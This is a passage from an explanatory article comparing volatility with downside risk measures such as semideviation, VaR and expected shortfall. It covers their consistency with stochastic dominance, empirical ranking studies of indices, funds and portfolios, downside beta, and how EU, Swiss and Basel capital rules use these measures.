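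No such converse holds for the standard deviation. Gamble A, which gains 90 with probability 0.1 and otherwise loses 10, has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 30. An even chance of gaining or losing 20 has the same mean but a standard deviation of 20. Someone with logarithmic utility and a wealth of 21 still prefers A, because the other gamble could leave them with 1.

### Judging return separately

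Defenders of variance can reply that it was only meant to rank risk, with return judged separately. Daníelsson and colleagues accept much of this. They argue that first-order dominance is partly a statement about expected return, so failing that test is a weak objection to a measure of risk. To compare risk alone, one can add a riskless amount to the prospect with the lower mean. In the coin toss example, the alternative then becomes a certain 50 instead of nothing. Every risk-averse person prefers the 50, which also has the lower standard deviation.

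Markowitz's procedure doesn't rule out the toss either. The toss has a higher mean and a higher variance than getting nothing for certain, so both options are efficient and the investor may choose either. This is a problem because nobody should want to get nothing for certain.

*On Extending the LP Computable Risk Measures to Account Downside Risk* (Krzemienowski and Ogryczak, 2005) describes a flaw common to every model that sets the mean against a measure of dispersion. Even when that measure is the semideviation, the efficient set can contain portfolios with little risk and so little return that every risk-averse investor would prefer another available portfolio. An early study by Porter and Gaumnitz, described in *From stochastic dominance to mean-risk models* (Ogryczak and Ruszczyński, 1999), found this pattern among more than 900 portfolios of randomly selected securities. Choices by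 variance and by second-order dominance were mostly similar, but the mean–variance set included some portfolios with low means and low variances that dominance ruled out.

The reply therefore justifies variance as a measure of risk, but not the set of options that variance leaves to the investor. Krzemienowski and Ogryczak suggest replacing the risk in the comparison with the mean minus the risk, which they call a safety measure. If risk is measured by the semideviation, receiving nothing for certain has a mean and a safety of 0, while the toss has a mean of 50 and a safety of 50 − 35.4 = 14.6. The toss is better on both counts, so receiving nothing for certain is eliminated. This works in general only if a dominating prospect never has a lower safety than the prospect it dominates, which depends on the risk measure and its weight.

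### A safe weight for the semideviation

Ogryczak and Ruszczyński proved that a weight of at most 1 on the semideviation is always safe. If X has second-order dominance over Y, then:

mean of X − semideviation of X ≥ mean of Y − semideviation of Y

The proof uses the curve L(t), a prospect's average shortfall below each target t. The curve's slope is the probability of falling short of t, so it gets steeper as t rises. The semivariance is twice the area under the curve up to the mean. The curve's height at the mean is the average shortfall below the mean, which is never larger than the semideviation because squaring gives extra weight to large shortfalls.

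Write μ for a mean and s for a semideviation. Dominance implies that the curve for X is never above the curve for Y and that μ_X is at least μ_Y. The area under X's curve up to μ_X then has two parts:

- Up to μ_Y, the area is at most the whole area for Y, which is half of s_Y².
- Between μ_Y and μ_X, the curve bends upwards, so the area is at most that of a trapezoid with width μ_X − μ_Y. The sides of the trapezoid are at most s_Y and s_X high.

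Adding the two parts and doubling gives:

s_X² ≤ s_Y² + (μ_X − μ_Y)(s_X + s_Y)

Subtracting s_Y² and dividing by s_X + s_Y gives s_X − s_Y ≤ μ_X − μ_Y. (If both semideviations are zero, the inequality holds trivially.) An improvement can therefore raise the semideviation, but never by more than it raises the mean. In the coin toss, the semideviation rises by 35.4 and the mean by 50. An improvement can't lower the score at weights below 1 either, because that score is a weighted average of the mean and the score at weight 1, and neither of those can fall.

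The limit cannot be higher than 1. Suppose the coin toss becomes a free lottery ticket that pays 100 with some probability and otherwise nothing. The table shows the weight above which the ticket loses to nothing for certain:

| Chance of winning | Standard deviation | Semideviation | Average shortfall below the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3.00 | 3.16 | 10.00 |
| 50% | 1.00 | 1.41 | 2.00 |
| 10% | 0.33 | 1.05 | 1.11 |
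| 1% | 0.10 | 1.005 | 1.01 |

As the prize becomes rarer, the limits for the two downside measures approach 1, while the limit for the standard deviation approaches zero, so no positive weight on the standard deviation is safe for every prospect. This is the semideviation's clearest advantage over the standard deviation. The coin toss makes the difference look much smaller, because the limit there is 1 for the standard deviation and 1.41 for the semideviation.

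A weight on the standard deviation can still be safe for a restricted set of prospects. Ogryczak and Ruszczyński show that weights up to 1 are safe if all the distributions are symmetric, and that weights up to 1/h are safe if no outcome lies more than h standard deviations above its prospect's mean. For example, if the best month in an investor's data is four standard deviations above the mean, a weight of up to 0.25 cannot favour a dominated portfolio. For the 1% ticket, the prize is 9.95 standard deviations above the mean, so the limit is 1/9.95, the 0.10 in the table.

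The problem disappears when returns are normally distributed. A normal distribution with a larger standard deviation always has a fatter lower tail, so a prospect can dominate another only if its standard deviation is no larger. The dominant prospect then has the better score at every weight.

The theorem applies to the semideviation and not directly to its square, the semivariance. With a weight on the semivariance, the coin toss for 0 or 100 ranks below a certain 0 once the weight exceeds 0.04, but a toss for 0 or 1,000 does so once the weight exceeds 0.004. Someone who puts a fixed weight on semivariance would therefore need to know how large the stakes can get.

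*On consistency of stochastic dominance and mean–semideviation models* (Ogryczak and Ruszczyński, 2001) extends the result to third-order dominance, which compares expected squared shortfalls at every target. Gamble A has third-order dominance over its mirror image B because its expected squared shortfall is never larger than B's. A and B have the same standard deviation, but the theorem guarantees that a mean–semideviation model with a weight of up to 1 on the semideviation never ranks B, which has more downside risk, above A.

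Consistency still allows ties between a prospect and one that it dominates. In an example from Ogryczak and Ruszczyński, an even chance of gaining or losing 20 has an average shortfall of 10, and so does a prospect with a 1% chance of gaining 1,000 and a 1% chance of losing 1,000. The semideviation separates these two (14.1 against 100), but it ties prospects that differ only in how they spread their gains, such as gamble A and the version of it with a rarer, larger prize. Ogryczak and Ruszczyński recommend breaking such ties by choosing the prospect with the smaller standard deviation. This agrees with second-order dominance because tied prospects always have equal means. A general measure is therefore useful even in a model that gives priority to downside risk.

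### Discarding part of the upside

Another approach keeps the variance but changes how it treats very large gains. Suppose the value of a prospect is:

Value = mean − (γ/2) × variance

Here γ expresses how averse to risk the investor is. Now let one outcome x, which has probability q, improve by a small amount ε. The mean rises by qε and the variance by about 2qε(x − μ), so the value changes by:

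qε × (1 − γ(x − μ))

This is negative only when x is more than 1/γ above the mean. Beyond that point, the penalty for the variance added by an extra unit of money outweighs the increase in the mean.

Maccheroni, Marinacci and colleagues (2009), in *Portfolio Selection with Monotone Mean‐Variance Preferences*, proposed preferences that match the mean–variance rule wherever it treats more money as better. Elsewhere, they use the closest approximation that never penalises an improvement. One way to calculate the new value is to let the investor give away part of any gain before applying the usual formula:

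Monotone value of X = the highest value of (X − Y), over all amounts Y ≥ 0 given away

With γ = 0.05, the coin toss has an ordinary value of 50 − 0.025 × 2,500 = −12.5, which is worse than receiving nothing. If the investor gives away 60 of the prize, an even chance of 0 or 40 remains, with a value of 20 − 0.025 × 400 = 10. No other gift produces a higher value, so the monotone value is 10, and the investor accepts the toss.

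*Dynamically Optimal Portfolios for Monotone Mean–Variance Preferences* (Černý, Ruf and Schweizer, 2025) shows that the Sharpe ratio, which divides the mean return above the riskless rate by the standard deviation, has the same defect. Suppose one investment pays −0.3, 0.6 or 1.2 with equal probabilities, and another pays −0.3, 0.6 or 2.4. The second is never worse, but its ratio is 0.802, while the first has a ratio of 0.811. If the holder of the second gives away 0.9 whenever it pays 2.4, its ratio rises to 0.816. An investor judged on this ratio would therefore gain by throwing money away. Choosing a smaller weight on risk, which was an option in the coin toss, is impossible here because the ratio has no such weight.

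The monotone value has a close connection to downside risk. Černý and colleagues write it in terms of a quadratic utility curve that becomes flat at its peak. Rearranging their formula gives:

Monotone value = the maximum over t of { t − 1/(2γ) − (γ/2) × E[(max(t − X, 0))²] }

The last term contains the average squared shortfall below a target t. If the formula used (t − X)² for all outcomes instead, it would give the ordinary mean–variance value, so the repair turns variance into a shortfall measure. The best target lies 1/γ above the mean of what the investor keeps. For the coin toss, it is 20 + 20 = 40. Even a moderate gain counts as a shortfall if it is below the target, but money beyond the target does not add to the risk. The repair works because a shortfall below a fixed target never increases when an outcome improves.

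The drawback is that the investor stops caring about money above the target, so a coin toss that pays 0 or a million also has a monotone value of 10. *Strictly monotone mean-variance preferences with applications to portfolio selection* (Wang and Chen, 2024) studies a broader class of preferences, under which the investor strictly prefers any improvement to a prospect.

For an investor who trades continuously, the repair may change nothing. *Continuous-Time Portfolio Choice Under Monotone Mean-Variance Preferences* shows that, in a market with an extra source of uncertainty that nobody can trade, the same strategies are optimal with and without the repair. The strategy that Černý and colleagues derive helps explain why. The investor holds risky assets in proportion to the gap between current wealth and a ceiling, much like portfolio insurance but with a ceiling on gains instead of a floor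 on losses. If prices move smoothly, the holdings shrink to almost nothing as wealth nears the ceiling, so there is never any excess to give away. But a sudden price jump can carry wealth past the ceiling. Černý and colleagues solve the problem for markets with such jumps, provided that returns in different periods are independent, and give conditions under which ordinary mean–variance portfolios remain efficient.

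### Measures of required capital

Any measure of variability, the semideviation as well as the standard deviation, is zero for a certain outcome and positive for an uncertain one. It therefore ranks the coin toss as riskier than getting nothing for certain, even though the toss has first-order dominance. A measure of variability can agree with dominance only when combined with the mean.

Measures of required capital already include the mean or something like it, so they face a stricter test. Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999), in *Coherent Measures of Risk*, proposed four properties for them and called measures that have all four coherent. If ρ(X) is the capital that a position X requires, the properties are:

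- **Monotonicity:** if X never pays less than Y, then ρ(X) ≤ ρ(Y).
- **Translation invariance:** adding a certain amount c reduces the requirement by c, so ρ(X + c) = ρ(X) − c.
- **Positive homogeneity:** multiplying a position by k multiplies the requirement by k, so ρ(kX) = kρ(X) for k ≥ 0.
- **Subadditivity:** combining positions never raises the total requirement, so ρ(X + Y) ≤ ρ(X) + ρ(Y).

*Spectral risk measures and uncertainty* (Berkhouch, Lakhnati and Righi, 2019) compares these properties with those of deviation measures, its term for measures of variability. The clearest difference is that receiving a guaranteed payment reduces required capital but not variability.

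Expected shortfall is coherent. VaR has every property except subadditivity, and this failure has caused a long dispute among regulators. A weight times the standard deviation, minus the mean, has every property except monotonicity, for which the rare-prize tickets give a counterexample at every positive weight. Replacing the standard deviation with the semideviation gives a measure with all four properties, provided the weight is at most 1. Its monotonicity follows from the theorem above, and its subadditivity follows from another result of Ogryczak and Ruszczyński, that the semideviation of a mixture of two positions is never more than the same mixture of their semideviations.

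Coherence alone does not guarantee agreement with second-order dominance. Daníelsson and colleagues cite a 2005 counterexample by De Giorgi, and another is easy to construct. Suppose a regulator requires capital equal to whatever a firm would lose if it rains tomorrow. This rule is coherent. But if rain and dry weather are equally likely, a bet that wins 1 in the rain and loses 100 otherwise requires less capital than no bet. This happens because the rule depends on whether losses occur in rain or dry weather, not just on their size and probability.

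### Pairs that dominance leaves unranked

A risk measure should at least agree with dominance, but one that does can still favour a bad choice. Laudagé and Liebrich (2025), in *When Risk Defies Order*, discuss a well-known choice between 1 dollar for certain and a lottery with a 99% chance of paying a million dollars. Almost everyone would take the lottery, but second-order dominance doesn't rank the two, because an extremely risk-averse person would refuse to risk ending up with nothing. Expected shortfall over the worst 0.5% of cases is −1 for the certain dollar and 0 for the lottery, so anyone who simply minimised it would choose the dollar over a near-certain million.

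To rank more pairs, one can leave some people out of the group that has to agree. Laudagé and Liebrich compare two lotteries:

- Lottery 1 pays 1 million dollars with probability 25% and otherwise nothing.
- Lottery 2 pays 400,000 dollars with probability 75% and loses 100,000 dollars otherwise.

They consider it reasonable to prefer Lottery 1, which cannot lose. But Lottery 2 has the higher mean (275,000 dollars against 250,000), so people with only slight risk aversion prefer it and second-order dominance gives no ranking. Following Meyer (1977), Laudagé and Liebrich consider only people who are at least as risk-averse as a chosen threshold. The threshold must be high to rank Lottery 1 first, because someone with exponential utility prefers it only if they would pay at least about 46,000 dollars to avoid a fair coin toss for 100,000 dollars. That much risk aversion is plausible for a household,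 but hardly for a bank.

They then find that surprisingly few measures of required capital can agree with such a group. Positive homogeneity is one obstacle. Suppose the threshold is a person with exponential utility, and a measure agrees with everyone at least that averse to risk. Multiplying all the stakes by ten has the same effect on this person's choices as multiplying their risk aversion by ten. A homogeneous measure ranks prospects the same way at any scale, so it must also agree with the group that remains when the threshold is ten or a thousand times higher. As the threshold rises, only the worst possible outcome matters. The only homogeneous measure that can agree with such a group is therefore the worst-case loss, which would require the full 100,000 dollars for Lottery 2 however unlikely the loss was.

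Expected shortfall is homogeneous, so at ordinary levels it cannot agree with such a group on every pair of prospects. It ranks Lottery 1 above Lottery 2 when it averages over less than the worst 31% of cases, and below Lottery 2 when it averages over more. The exponential measure from the previous section, (1/γ) × ln E[exp(γ × loss)], agrees with the group if γ is at least the threshold. However, it is not homogeneous, and doubling a risky position more than doubles the capital required.

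## How often the two kinds rank options differently

Volatility and downside measures usually rank diversified stock portfolios in much the same way. Their rankings differ far more for investments that usually earn a little and occasionally lose a lot, and for those that usually lose and occasionally gain a great deal. When investors use past returns to build a portfolio, minimising variance can produce less downside risk than minimising a downside measure.

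### Country and industry indices

Estrada ranked 112 stock indices, covering 47 countries and 65 industries, by volatility and by seven downside measures. The rankings used monthly returns up to the end of 2024, and the downside measures all had a target of 0. The rank correlation with volatility averaged 0.86 across the seven measures, where 1 means the rankings are identical and 0 means they are unrelated.

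| Downside measure | All 112 indices | Developed countries | Emerging countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value at risk (VaR) | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Semideviation | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Average shortfall | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| Average loss in losing months | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.97 |
| Worst month | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.81 |
| Maximum drawdown (largest fall from a peak) | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| Probability of loss | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.29 |

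If the two sets of scores are jointly normal, a rank correlation of 0.97 means that the two measures put roughly one in 13 pairs of indices in opposite order. At 0.86, the share is about one in six, and at 0.66, about one in four.

Semideviation and volatility rank the indices so similarly because the indices have similarly shaped returns. In Estrada's figures, every index's semideviation is between 0.56 and 0.77 times its volatility. Volatility varies almost fourfold, from 3.7% a month for food producers to 14.6% for Turkey, so it largely determines both rankings.

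The correlation between VaR and volatility is nearly perfect partly because Estrada assumed normal returns and calculated VaR as a multiple of the standard deviation minus the mean. Without VaR, the average correlation falls to 0.84. The correlation for the probability of loss in emerging countries, which is not statistically significant, is low because the 24 countries differed little on this measure. All of them lost money in between 41% and 49% of months.

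Even when the measures are highly correlated overall, indices with similar volatility can differ greatly in downside risk. Belgium and Japan both had a volatility of 5.8% a month. Belgium lost money in fewer months (40.8% against 43.3%), but its worst month was a loss of 36.6%, compared with 19.4% for Japan. Telecommunications companies and water utilities had almost the same volatility and worst month, but their maximum drawdowns were 74.4% and 39.0%. Unlike volatility and semideviation, drawdown depends on the order of returns, because a long run of modest losses adds up to one large fall.

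Estrada concludes that volatility remains popular because everyone knows it and it is a good proxy for downside risk, but adds that the article is not a defence of volatility. The evidence also covers only stock portfolios. An index averages the returns of many companies, which removes much of the asymmetry that a single share's returns can have.

### Rankings of funds

Martin Eling and Frank Schuhmacher found in 2007 that the choice of measure made almost no difference to the ranking of individual hedge funds, even though hedge funds should be a harder test because many borrow, sell short and trade options. Adcock, Areal and colleagues (2010), in *Does the use of downside risk-adjusted measures impact the performance*, describe this finding and several similar ones, including one for an investment bank's trading book.

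These studies rank performance, not just risk. The Sortino ratio replaces the standard deviation in the Sharpe ratio with a downside deviation, and other ratios use VaR or expected shortfall (ES). All have the same numerator, the mean return above the riskless rate, which makes their rankings more similar. If one fund earns 1% above the riskless rate and another earns 0.2%, the first ranks higher unless its measured risk is more than five times as large.

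Zakamulin (2010), in *The Choice of Performance Measure Does Influence the Evaluation of Hedge Funds*, disputes the conclusion that the choice of measure doesn't matter. According to Adcock and colleagues' account, measures rank funds differently only if the funds' returns depart from normality in different ways. Suppose every fund's returns are a scaled copy of gamble B, which loses 90 with probability 0.1 and otherwise gains 10. Each fund's semideviation is then 0.95 times its standard deviation, so the two measures rank the funds identically even though every fund's returns are highly skewed. High rank correlations therefore show that the funds' return distributions have similar shapes, which need not be symmetric.

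Studies of more varied returns found less agreement. In 2003, Pedersen and Rudholm-Alfvin compared rankings of financial institutions and very small British companies. The rank correlations reached about 0.8 when returns were symmetric, but some fell below 0.05 when returns were asymmetric. Adcock and colleagues found fairly strong agreement for British investment trusts, listed companies that hold portfolios of other investments. Agreement was considerably weaker in simulated returns whose skewness and tails varied more.

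The drop was especially large in Cohen's kappa, which measures how often two methods put a fund in the same category, after allowing for chance. Kappa may matter more to someone choosing a fund than a correlation over the whole list, because an investor who buys only from the top tenth doesn't benefit from agreement about the rest.

Heuson, Hutchinson and Kumar (2019), in *Predicting Hedge Fund Performance When Fund Returns Are Skewed*, found that conventional performance measures overrate managers whose funds have negatively skewed returns and underrate those whose funds have positively skewed returns. They interpret skewness as partly a sign of skill in avoiding large drawdowns. They report that a measure that allows for this skill was most useful in economic crises, with a risk-adjusted outperformance of 5.5% a year.

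### Portfolios built from past returns

Choosing a portfolio is harder than ranking a fixed list, because the investor must estimate the risk of every possible mix. Grootveld and Hallerbach (1999) compared portfolios of major American asset classes built with variance and with downside measures. The portfolios built with downside measures held slightly more bonds on average. Grootveld and Hallerbach also found that only a few downside measures have better theoretical properties than variance, and that the measures differ markedly in how accurately investors can estimate them.

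Rigamonti (2020), in *Mean-Variance Optimization Is a Good Choice*, tested how portfolios performed after they were chosen, using weekly returns from 1990 to 2016 on 28 of the 30 companies in the Dow Jones index. Rigamonti used the previous five or ten years of returns to build portfolios that minimised variance, semivariance or 95% ES, then recorded their performance over the next 843 weeks, updating the data as time passed. Only some versions allowed short selling. Another portfolio held equal amounts of every stock.

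With five years of data, the two minimum-variance portfolios had the lowest downside deviation, closely followed by the minimum-semivariance portfolio without short selling. The ranking by ES is more striking:

1. a minimum-variance portfolio;
2. minimum semivariance without short selling;
3. minimum semivariance with short selling;
4. minimum ES without short selling.

The portfolio designed to minimise expected shortfall ranked only fourth on that measure. Using ten years of data instead of five improved the optimised portfolios' results, but minimising variance still gave the lowest downside deviation. The equally weighted portfolio had the highest Sortino ratio with the five-year window and nearly the highest with the ten-year window.

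The amount of data helps explain this. Five years contain about 260 weeks, so the worst 5% is only 13 weeks, and the method has to choose 28 weights from these. It can easily find a mix that would have done unusually well in those 13 weeks, but the next bad weeks will be different. The minimum-variance method uses all 260 weeks.

The test was not entirely even, though, because the variance portfolios had the benefit of shrinkage while the semivariance portfolios used Estrada's approximation. The 28 companies were also large and well established, so the results may not apply to assets with more unusual returns.

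Rigamonti removed one of these problems in simulations with only two stocks, where a search through possible mixes could find the exact semivariance portfolio. Minimising variance still gave the lowest downside deviation when returns were symmetric or negatively skewed. With moderately positive skew, the exact semivariance portfolio had the lowest downside deviation, but only with more than 480 months of data. With very positive skew, it never did better than the variance portfolio that used shrinkage. Rigamonti suggests this is because heavy tails make semivariance especially hard to estimate. Across 100 stocks, skewness and heaviness of tails had a correlation of 0.89, so the stocks for which semivariance should help most are often those for which it is least reliable.

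Rigamonti later worked on a compromise, published by Ferrari, Paterlini and colleagues (2024), in *Smoothed semicovariance estimation for portfolio selection*. Ordinary semivariance gives a period a weight of 1 if the portfolio falls below its target and 0 if it does not. The new estimator uses a gradual weight:

Weight = 1 − F(deviation from target / θ)

Here F is the distribution function of the portfolio's deviations. A very small θ makes the weight switch sharply from 1 to 0, which gives the minimum-semivariance portfolio. A very large θ weights every period equally, which gives the minimum-variance portfolio if the target is the mean.

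The method starts with equal holdings, weights each past period by how badly that portfolio did, and finds the portfolio with the lowest weighted variance. It then recalculates the weights and repeats until the holdings settle, so the final holdings don't have to be known in advance. Ferrari and colleagues found in simulated and real data that intermediate values of θ could give better results on new returns than either extreme.

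The best weight on past gains therefore depends on both preferences and the amount of data, and it should shrink with more data.

### Downside beta and share prices

If many investors care mainly about losses, share prices may reflect it. A share that falls especially hard in a declining market would be unpopular, so its price would be lower and its average return higher. Researchers measure this tendency with downside beta, which uses only the periods when the market's return is below its average:

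Downside beta = covariance of share and market in those periods / variance of the market in those periods

Ang, Chen and Xing (2006), in *Downside Risk*, calculated downside beta for shares on the New York Stock Exchange between 1963 and 2001, using a year of daily returns at a time, and sorted the shares into five groups by the result. The group with the lowest downside beta earned 2.7% a year more than the riskless rate, and the group with the highest earned 14.5% more.

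Shares with a high downside beta usually have a high ordinary beta too, so part of this gap could be a reward for ordinary market risk. Ang and colleagues therefore sorted shares by the difference between the two betas. The top and bottom groups had the same average ordinary beta, 0.98, but their returns still differed by 6.6 percentage points. After further adjustments, including for company size, they estimated the premium for downside risk at about 6% a year.

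However, the betas and the returns came from the same 12 months, so nobody could have known those betas when buying the shares. Levi and Welch (2018), in *Market-Beta and Downside Risk*, show how much this matters even for ordinary beta. In the same sample, an extra 1.0 of beta went with 8.4% more return a year when they measured both over the same period. When they used the previous year's beta, the figure was −0.3%, statistically indistinguishable from zero. They compare the problem to takeovers. Shares in companies that receive a bid gain 20% to 30% on average, but this gain is a surprise, not a reward for bearing takeover risk.

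The results for downside beta changed in the same way. It had a strong positive relationship with returns in the same year, but the previous year's downside beta had either no significant relationship with later returns or a negative one.

Levi and Welch also tested whether a share's downside beta in one year predicts its downside beta in the next, using American shares from 1927 to 2016. An extra 1.0 of downside beta predicted only 0.39 more the following year, while an extra 1.0 of ordinary beta predicted 0.64 more downside beta. Once they knew a share's ordinary beta, its past downside beta added almost nothing to the forecast.

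Downside beta uses only about half the trading days, which makes it noisier. But ordinary beta remained the better predictor even when calculated from an equally small number of randomly chosen days. Including both rises and falls gives a wider range of market returns, which makes it easier to fit the line relating the share's returns to the market's.

In a typical year, a share's upside and downside betas differed by about 0.5, but a difference of that size predicted a difference of only about 0.05 the next year. Most of the measured difference was either measurement error or had disappeared by the following year. Rankings based on estimated risks can therefore differ a great deal even when rankings based on the true risks would be similar.

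Ordinary beta also helped predict which shares would lose more in bad markets. On days when the market fell by at least 1.4%, shares with a beta below 0.5 in the previous year lost about 0.8% on average, while those with a beta above 1 lost 3.1%. The published version of the paper, *Symmetric and Asymmetric Market Betas and Downside Risk* (2020), concludes that downside betas are not useful for hedging or for explaining returns.

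Ang and colleagues anticipated part of this criticism. They argue that risk changes over time, so a test based on old betas has little power to detect a real premium. They also report that past downside beta predicted the next month's returns for most shares, except the most volatile ones. Levi and Welch reply that this test included few other explanations for the returns.

For an investor choosing shares today, Levi and Welch have the better argument, because only past betas are available. Their results are weaker evidence about what investors care about, because if past downside beta predicts future downside beta so poorly, it could fail to predict returns even in a market where everyone disliked downside risk. The evidence from other assets is also mixed. Lettau, Maggiori and Weber reported in 2014 that downside beta helps explain differences in returns between asset classes, and Levi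 and Welch found that some of those relationships held when they used only past data. The most intriguing relationship involves government bonds, but the data cover only 1995 to 2011.

### Steady gains with rare large losses

A put option gives its buyer the right to sell an asset at a fixed price. The seller collects a fee and usually keeps it, but has to pay out if the asset's price falls far enough. Suppose an option-selling fund gains 1% in 98% of months and loses 24% in the other 2%. Its mean return is 0.5% a month. Compare it with a stock fund whose returns are normal, with the same mean and a standard deviation of 4%:

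| Measure (% a month) | Option seller | Stock fund | Riskier fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation | 3.5 | 4.0 | stock fund |
| Probability of loss | 2 | 45 | stock fund |
| Average shortfall below 0 | 0.5 | 1.4 | stock fund |
| 95% VaR | −1.0 | 6.1 | stock fund |
| Semideviation | 3.5 | 2.8 | option seller |
| 95% ES | 9.0 | 7.8 | option seller |
| 99% VaR | 24.0 | 8.8 | option seller |
| 99% ES | 24.0 | 10.2 | option seller |

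The option seller looks safer than the stock fund by volatility and by three of the downside measures. The rankings differ mostly according to how strongly a measure responds to the size of rare losses. With a riskless rate of 0, the option seller also has the higher Sharpe ratio (0.14 against 0.13), but the stock fund has the higher Sortino ratio (0.20 against 0.15).

Volatility's ranking is not clearly wrong here. An investor with logarithmic utility who put all their money into one fund would consider the option seller equivalent to a guaranteed return of 0.43% a month, and the stock fund equivalent to 0.42%. If they borrowed interest-free to double their investment, those figures would become 0.63% and 0.68%, so they would prefer the stock fund. The right choice therefore depends on how much of the investor's wealth is at risk. The rankings by standard deviation and by semideviation about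 the mean stay the same, because doubling the investment doubles both measures for each fund.

The disagreement among the downside measures tends to disappear further into the tail. Danielsson, Jorgensen and colleagues (2005), in *Comparing downside risk measures for heavy tailed distribution*, show that prominent downside measures rank heavy-tailed assets consistently. A simple case shows why. Suppose the probability of a loss larger than x is (s/x)^α for large x, where s sets the scale of the losses and a smaller α means a heavier tail. For α above 1:

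VaR = s × p^(−1/α)

ES = VaR × α/(α − 1)

Two assets with the same α then have the same ratio of ES to VaR, so both measures rank them by s. If α differs, the asset with the smaller α is riskier on both measures once p is small enough, but p may have to be so small that it corresponds to losses rarer than any in the data.

The option seller's record has the same problem. The fund has a 48% chance (0.98³⁶) of going three years without a loss, and a 9% chance of going ten. A record without losses would show zero volatility, zero semideviation and an ES that is a gain of 1%, so the seller would look like the safer fund on every measure in the table. A downside measure doesn't help an investor who estimates it from a record with no bad months. They would have to work out from the option contracts what the fund would lose if the market fell by 20% or 30%.

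Fund managers can also exploit the difference between the measures. If clients judge them by the Sharpe ratio, they can raise it by selling options against rare events. *Generalized Sharpe Ratios and Portfolio Performance Evaluation* (Koekebakker and Zakamouline, 2007) proposes a version of the ratio that allows for skewness. It leaves the ranking of funds with normally distributed returns unchanged, but ranks funds lower if they risk large losses and higher if they have a chance of large gains. The paper illustrates it with portfolios whose Sharpe ratios have been manipulated. The high correlations for stock indices are weak evidence about such portfolios, because national stock markets are not designed to score well on volatility.

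Rigamonti gives a cleaner comparison of two simulated series of returns. Both have a mean of 0.02 and a standard deviation of 0.08, so their Sharpe ratios are equal. One gets most of its volatility from a few catastrophic losses and has a Sortino ratio of 0.242. The other gets it from large gains and has a ratio of 0.491. (The paper gives the target as 0.05, but that would make both ratios negative. A target of 0.005 would fit the figures.)

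### Rare large gains and the effect of pooling

Venture investments have the opposite shape, since most new companies return little and a few return many times the money. Suppose an investor puts 1 into one of two companies. The first pays back 10.5 with probability 0.1 and 0.5 with probability 0.9. The second pays back 3 or nothing, with equal probability. Both have a mean payoff of 1.5.

The long shot's standard deviation is 3.0, twice the other company's. But its semideviation is lower, at 0.95 against 1.06, and its worst loss is half the stake instead of all of it. The probability of loss again gives the same ranking as standard deviation, because the long shot loses money nine times out of ten.

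Pooling can remove this disagreement. A venture fund that divides its money equally among 100 independent long shots has a standard deviation of 0.30 per unit invested, compared with 0.15 for a fund of 100 independent companies of the other type. Returns on both funds are close to symmetric, so the semideviations are about 0.20 and 0.11. The fund of long shots is riskier on both measures, although a single long shot has a lower semideviation than a single company of the other type.

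Insurance works the same way when claims are independent. Suppose each policy has the option seller's odds, with a 98% chance of gaining 1 and a 2% chance of losing 24. One policy has a skewness of −6.9, but the total for 10,000 independent policies has a skewness of about −0.07. Car insurance is close to this case because one driver's accident seldom causes another's. If the policies all cover earthquake damage in one city, they lose money together and the total stays as skewed as a single policy. Options on the same stock market also lose money together, so selling thousands of them gives a fund little protection.

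## Setting capital for insurers and banks

The capital of an insurer or a bank is the amount by which its assets exceed what it owes. Regulators require capital so that policyholders and depositors still get their money after a bad year. Gains and losses affect this protection differently, because a firm cannot pay claims in a bad year with the profit it would have made in a good one.

An insurer whose annual result follows gamble A can lose at most 10, so it needs capital of 10 to be sure of paying its debts. If the result follows the mirror image, gamble B, the insurer needs 90. Setting capital at a multiple of the standard deviation would give the same amount in both cases. This is the clearest case for a downside measure, and the main rules for insurers and banks all use one, though not all use the same one.

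### The rules in late 2026

Solvency II, the European Union's rules for insurers, bases capital requirements on value at risk (VaR). Under Article 101, an insurer's requirement is the VaR of its basic own funds (roughly, assets minus liabilities) at 99.5% confidence over one year. The article's text is given in *Calculation of the Solvency Capital Requirement*, from the EU's insurance authority, EIOPA. An insurer therefore passes if it has at most a 0.5% chance of owing more than it owns a year from now. The calculation covers existing contracts and the business the insurer expects to write in the next 12 months.

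The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2025/2* (2025) revises Solvency II. It entered into force on 28 January 2025 and applies from 30 January 2027. It leaves Article 101 unchanged but adds an exception (Article 105a in the EUR-Lex text). An insurer needs only enough capital to absorb an immediate 22% fall in the price of shares it plans to hold for more than five years on average. If annual share returns were normal with a mean of 6% and a standard deviation of 18%, shares would lose more than 22% in about one year in 17. A one-in-200 standard would require enough capital to absorb a fall of about 40%. To qualify for the exception, an insurer must show that it could avoid selling the shares for five years even under stress, so it would have time to wait for a recovery.

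On 18 February 2026, the European Commission published a more detailed regulation that also changes the capital treatment of long-term shares and securitised loans, according to Debevoise's *European Commission Adopts Amendments to the Solvency II Delegated Regulation* (2026).

Switzerland uses expected shortfall (ES) instead. The insurance supervision ordinance, as amended by the Swiss Federal Council's *Verordnung über die Beaufsichtigung von privaten Versicherungsunternehmen* (2023), requires insurers to hold enough capital that the average of the worst 1% of year-end results is not negative.

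Swiss insurers as a group hold far more capital than the required minimum. The *SST 2024 Survey* (2024) by FINMA, the Swiss regulator, reports that 131 insurers had 192.5 billion francs of capital at the start of 2024, against a requirement of 75.9 billion.

For banks, the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision sets international standards that each country writes into its own law. Its 2019 standard for market risk, the risk of losses from changes in market prices, replaced 99% VaR with 97.5% ES in banks' own models. For loans, Basel's model-based formula is still based on a 99.9% VaR over one year. Countries have adopted the market-risk standard at different speeds, and in June 2025 the European Commission postponed its use for EU banks' capital requirements to 1 January 2027.

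The percentages look further apart than they are, because ES averages over cases worse than VaR. The table compares the levels for three kinds of loss:

| Loss | 99.5% VaR (EU insurers) | 99% ES (Swiss insurers) | 99% VaR (old Basel) | 97.5% ES (new Basel) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, mean 0, standard deviation 1 | 2.58 | 2.67 | 2.33 | 2.34 |
| Exceeds x with probability 1/x³ | 5.85 | 6.96 | 4.64 | 5.13 |
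| Exceeds x with probability 1/x² | 14.1 | 20.0 | 10.0 | 12.6 |

For normally distributed losses, the Swiss level requires 3% more capital than the EU level, and the new Basel level requires almost the same as the old one. For losses with the heaviest tail, the Swiss level requires 41% more than the EU level, and the new Basel level 26% more than the old one. So the choice between VaR and ES matters mainly to firms that can suffer rare, very large losses.

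### Losses beyond the percentile

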